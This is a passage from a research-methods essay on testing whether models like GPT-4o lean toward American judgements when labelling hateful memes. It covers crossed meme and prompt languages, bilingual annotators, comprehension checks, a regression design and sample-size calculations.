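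| *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* | One set of labels per dataset | Changes with dataset | Six languages, plus translated captions | English, or the meme's language | Mostly local |
| Ananthram and colleagues (art task) | Grouped by language, not country | English or Chinese | No caption | English or Chinese | Mostly Western art |

When American and Indian labels differ in Multi3Hate, the cause could be the country or the translation. CREHate is entirely in English, which rules out translation as a cause but means the dataset can't be used to measure language effects. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* varies the language of the prompt and of the typed caption, but it has no labels from a second country to compare.

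When Bui and colleagues ran out of participants living in India and China for Multi3Hate, they also accepted people from those countries who lived elsewhere, so the annotators' country of residence wasn't entirely fixed either. Still, Multi3Hate is the best starting point for a new experiment because its memes already exist in five languages.

### Every combination of meme and prompt language

With five languages, there are 25 ways to pair a meme's language with a prompt's. Bui and colleagues tested nine of them: English prompts with memes in all five languages, and German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin prompts with memes in the same language. They never asked in Hindi about an English meme. For GPT-4o with typed captions, the US gap for India was:

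| | English prompt | Hindi prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **English meme** | 12.3 points | Not tested |
| **Hindi meme** | 7.4 points | 7.9 points |

The missing combination, English memes with a Hindi prompt, matters because GPT-4o understood the English memes best. If Hindi instructions lead a model to judge as Indians do, the effect should be easiest to see on memes the model understands well. If the Hindi prompt had the same small effect on English memes as on Hindi ones, the missing figure would be about 12.8 points. A figure of 8 points would suggest that the prompt's language matters.

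A smaller gap could also mean that GPT-4o didn't fully understand the Hindi instructions, so researchers would still have to compare the changes across all five countries' labels. They could also test Spanish prompts about the same English memes. If these narrowed the gap for India as much as Hindi prompts did, the connection between Hindi and India could not explain the narrowing.

*Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses a crossed design of this kind for knowledge questions, combining the language of each question with the culture it is about. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* varies the cultural cue separately from the prompt language. Its prompts are in English or Chinese and specify an American perspective, a Chinese one or neither, which gives six combinations per model.

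In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked ten language models questions about values. They found that naming a cultural perspective in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to local people's values than writing the prompt in the local language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the perspective in an English prompt.

More recent models also respond to such cues. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 101 survey questions for 13 language-country pairs. Mentioning a country often changed the answers substantially, but some changes did not bring them closer to the answers of people there. The 21,008 answers amount to one for each combination of model, question, language-country pair and prompt type, so some of the changes might be no larger than the differences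 between two runs of the same prompt.

### Countries that share a language

If annotators from Spain and Mexico judged the same Spanish-language memes, differences between their labels could not come from translation. The model would give one answer per meme, so any difference in its accuracy against the two sets of labels would come from the annotators. Lee and colleagues suggest extending their approach to other languages spoken in several countries, such as Spanish.

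The comparison with the United States would be less clean, because the Americans judged English captions. If a model had a US gap of 6 points for Mexico and 2 for Spain, translation could explain the 2 points the two countries share, but not the other 4.

People who share a language can still understand the same word differently. "Coger" is an everyday verb for "take" in Spain but a vulgar word for sex in Mexico. Native speakers from both countries would need to check the captions.

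Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) included Portuguese in their study of values, *Multilingual != Multicultural*, because Portugal and Brazil share the language but differ in values. Without naming a country, they asked six models from Google and OpenAI to imagine surveying ten people about a topic. One of the six, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also classified all the imagined replies as for or against, and the researchers compared the results with the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey.

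When asked in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. In Danish, three were closer to American than to local values, and in Portuguese, none were. Whether a model seems to favour American values can therefore depend on the language researchers choose, and a result for Hindi may not apply to Spanish.

The same study shows why it helps to focus on disagreements. For most pairs of countries in the survey, values correlated at 0.7 to 0.95, so a model that matches one country will match most others fairly well too. Only the questions on which two countries differ can show which of them the model follows.

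### Annotators who read both languages

Bilingual annotators could show whether translation changes people's judgements. The seven bilingual people in Multi3Hate explained why American and Indian labels differed, but they did not label the memes in both languages. A better test would be to recruit people in India who are fluent in Hindi and English, and show each of them some memes in Hindi and others in English. Nobody should see both versions of a meme, because they would remember their first judgement.

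If language made no difference, labels from Indians reading Hindi and Indians reading English should match on about 80 to 85% of the memes, based on the earlier rough estimate for two panels from one country. Agreement of 70% would mean that the Hindi and English versions are not equivalent. With a second Hindi panel, researchers could measure the expected agreement instead of estimating it.

The English-reading Indians could then be compared with the Americans, whose labels match the existing Indian ones on 67% of the memes. If agreement stayed at about 67%, translation would not be the reason the two groups disagree. If it rose to 78%, the rate of agreement between Americans and Germans, language would account for much of the disagreement.

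Indians who are fluent in English are not typical of the country, so all the Indian panels in this comparison would have to be bilingual. An insult may also feel milder in a second language, even if the translation is perfect, so the test would show the total effect of language on the labels but not how much of it comes from translation errors.

### Checking that the model understood the meme

To rule out errors of comprehension, researchers could ask the model about each meme's meaning and analyse only the memes that it understood.

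The questions should be about facts, such as whom the joke is about and which event it refers to. "Does this meme demean anyone?" is a poor choice, because the answer depends on the norms that the experiment is meant to measure. Researchers should also ask the factual questions in a separate conversation, so that they don't influence the model's verdict.

One correct answer isn't enough evidence, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. It would get two such questions right only about 6% of the time. Repeating the questions would also help. *MSQA* (2026) tested 21 language models five times each on 1,064 questions written by native speakers in 11 language groups. The models did not reliably repeat their correct answers across runs, and those that generally performed well in a language often had poor knowledge of the culture.

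The comparison between languages should use only memes that the model understood in both. Otherwise, the Hindi results might come from a smaller and easier set of memes than the English ones. This restriction could remove many memes. If GPT-4o understood both versions of 170 out of 300 memes, only about 56 of the 99 memes that Americans and Indians dispute would remain, assuming disputed memes are no harder to understand than others.

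Annotators should answer the same questions, since they can miss an allusion too, as the Americans may have done with the Cologne meme.

### How much do answers change with the wording alone?

A Hindi prompt differs from an English one in its wording as well as its language. Back-translation can help separate the two. Researchers translate the English prompt into Hindi, have someone else translate it back into English, and test the result alongside the original. If the back-translated English prompt changes the US gap as much as the Hindi prompt does, the change may be due to wording rather than language.

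Small changes in a question's format can greatly change a model's answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave five language models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of the full text of an answer, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

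The answer options can also affect how biased a model appears. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of human lives in different countries, it favoured some countries when forced to choose but always answered "no preference" when that option was available. Bui and colleagues let their annotators answer "I don't know" but gave the models only "hate" and "non-hate". Some of a model's apparent agreement with Americans may therefore come from forced choices on memes it cannot clearly classify. Repeating the test with a third option would show how many such memes there are.

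Text-only studies disagree about whether the language of the prompt has an effect beyond such changes:

- Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language, but that the same question could get different answers in English and Chinese.
- Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked four models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site. Most differences between the English and Chinese answers were not significant.

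The second result is weak evidence that language doesn't matter. Negru and colleagues had only a few dozen relevant statements for some of the six cultural dimensions they measured, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also used Google Translate for the Chinese prompts and did not have a Chinese speaker check them, so the differences they did find could be due to translation.

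Models may also be less consistent in some languages than in others. Rystrøm and colleagues found that models' answers varied more between repeated runs than resampled survey data did, particularly outside English. Consistency was a better predictor than language ability of how well a model matched human values. Inconsistent answers on Hindi memes would shrink the US gap just as random errors would, so experiments need several wordings and several runs in each language.

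Researchers also need to test any remedy in more than one language. In *MCEval*, Huang, Yang and Zhang (2025) used controlled rephrasing in a test covering 13 cultures and 13 languages, and found that approaches that looked successful in English could create substantial disadvantages elsewhere.

### Analysing the disputed memes

The analysis needs only the disputed memes, since the others add nothing to the gap. For every answer about a meme that Americans and Indians label differently, researchers record whether it matches the American label. If p is the probability of a match, a logistic regression can model its log-odds as

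ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁M + β₂P + β₃MP + H(γ₀ + γ₁M + γ₂P + γ₃MP) + u.

The terms have the following meanings:

- M is 1 for a Hindi meme and 0 for an English one, and P is 1 for a Hindi prompt and 0 for an English one.
- H is ½ if the American majority found the meme hateful, and −½ if the Indian majority did.
- β₀ measures how strongly the model leans towards American labels when the meme and the prompt are both in English. A value of 0 means no leaning.
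- β₁ and β₂ show how a Hindi meme and a Hindi prompt change that leaning, and β₃ shows any further change when both are in Hindi.
- The γ terms measure strictness, which may also change with the language. A negative γ₀ means that the model tends to label disputed memes "not hate" when everything is in English.
- u is a random effect for the meme, which allows each meme to have its own tendency to attract the American label.

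Without H, leniency would appear in the regression as a preference for American judgements. Most of the disputed memes are hateful only under the Indian label, so a model that flagged 16% of them, regardless of who found them hateful, would match the American label 59% of the time. With H included, its β₀ would be 0 and its γ₀ strongly negative. If the model flagged 43% of the memes that were hateful only under the American label and 16% of those hateful only under the Indian label, β₀ would be about 0.7 (ignoring u).

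The random effect matters because two meme languages, two prompt languages and six wordings produce 24 answers per meme, and these answers are not independent. Memes that share a picture are also related, so the regression should have a second random effect for the template.

In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) show how much such controls can matter. They analysed nearly 220,000 judgements of offensive text from five datasets, and modelled whether a language model gave the same label as each annotator. The annotators' gender and ethnicity, together with the dataset, explained very little (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means that the statistical model explains nothing). Adding the annotator's label and strictness, the difficulty of the text and the agreement within each demographic group raised the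 pseudo-R² to 0.213.

Some differences between groups remained after these controls. The models still agreed less with Black annotators than with white ones, and the estimated difference was larger than before. Controlling for strictness in Multi3Hate could likewise reveal a hidden bias or make an apparent one disappear.

Several results would point to different explanations:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
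|---|---|
| β₀ is well above 0 and the language terms are near 0, even on memes the model understood | The model leans towards American judgements in both languages |
| β₀ is near 0 and γ₀ is well below 0 | The model flags few memes |
| Hindi memes shrink the US gap for every country, but not on memes the model understood | The model misreads or misunderstands Hindi captions |
| Hindi prompts shrink the US gap mainly for India, and back-translated English prompts don't | The language of the prompt acts as a cultural cue |
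| The leaning disappears when the Indian annotators read English captions | Translation affected the labels |

The first result would be the best evidence of cultural bias, but finding where the bias came from would require matched models like the ones Ananthram and colleagues trained.

With so many languages, countries and models, at least one comparison will probably look significant by chance. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before running such experiments. Here, the plan should include the main comparison and the number of questions a model must answer correctly to count as having understood a meme.

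### How many memes would be enough?

Suppose a model matches the American label on 60% of disputed memes instead of the 50% expected without any leaning. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

disputed memes. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

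Americans and Germans disagree on 22% of the memes in Multi3Hate, so a dataset would need about 880 memes to include 194 disputed ones. Multi3Hate has only 66 disputed memes, which give about a 37% chance of detecting a 60% share. The share would have to be about 67% for the chance of detection to reach 80%. Americans and Indians disagree more often, so about 590 memes would be enough for that comparison.

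Allowing for strictness raises the number of disputed memes required from 194 to about 224, or roughly 1,000 memes in total. This is because only about a third of the memes that Americans and Germans dispute are hateful by the American label, and an uneven split gives less information about the difference between the two groups.

Detecting an effect of language takes a similar number of memes. Suppose switching from English to Hindi memes changes the model's answer on 30% of the memes that Americans and Indians label differently, with 20% moving to the Indian label and 10% to the American one. Researchers would need about 233 of these disputed memes to detect the shift, or about 700 memes in total.

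Noise in the labels is a bigger problem. On memes that are disputed only by chance, a model should match each country's label about half the time. If half of the disputed memes were of this kind, a model that matched one country's label on 60% of the others would match it on about 55% overall. Distinguishing 55% from an even split would take about 780 disputed memes, which for the United States and Germany means a total of about 3,600 memes.

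It would be cheaper to have new annotators judge the disputed memes again and keep only those on which annotators from the two countries still disagree. This would apply the idea behind CREHate's test on unanimous posts to both countries at once. If half of the disagreements were due to chance and the second vote removed all of those, about 1,800 memes would be enough.

New memes should also use new pictures. If researchers made 880 memes from the same 45 templates, each template would have about four disputed memes. Even a correlation of 0.1 between the model's results on memes with the same picture would then raise the number of memes needed by about a third.

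Such a study is feasible. With five votes per country, labelling 880 memes in the United States and Germany would take 8,800 votes, not many more than the about 7,500 that Bui and colleagues collected for 300 memes in five countries.
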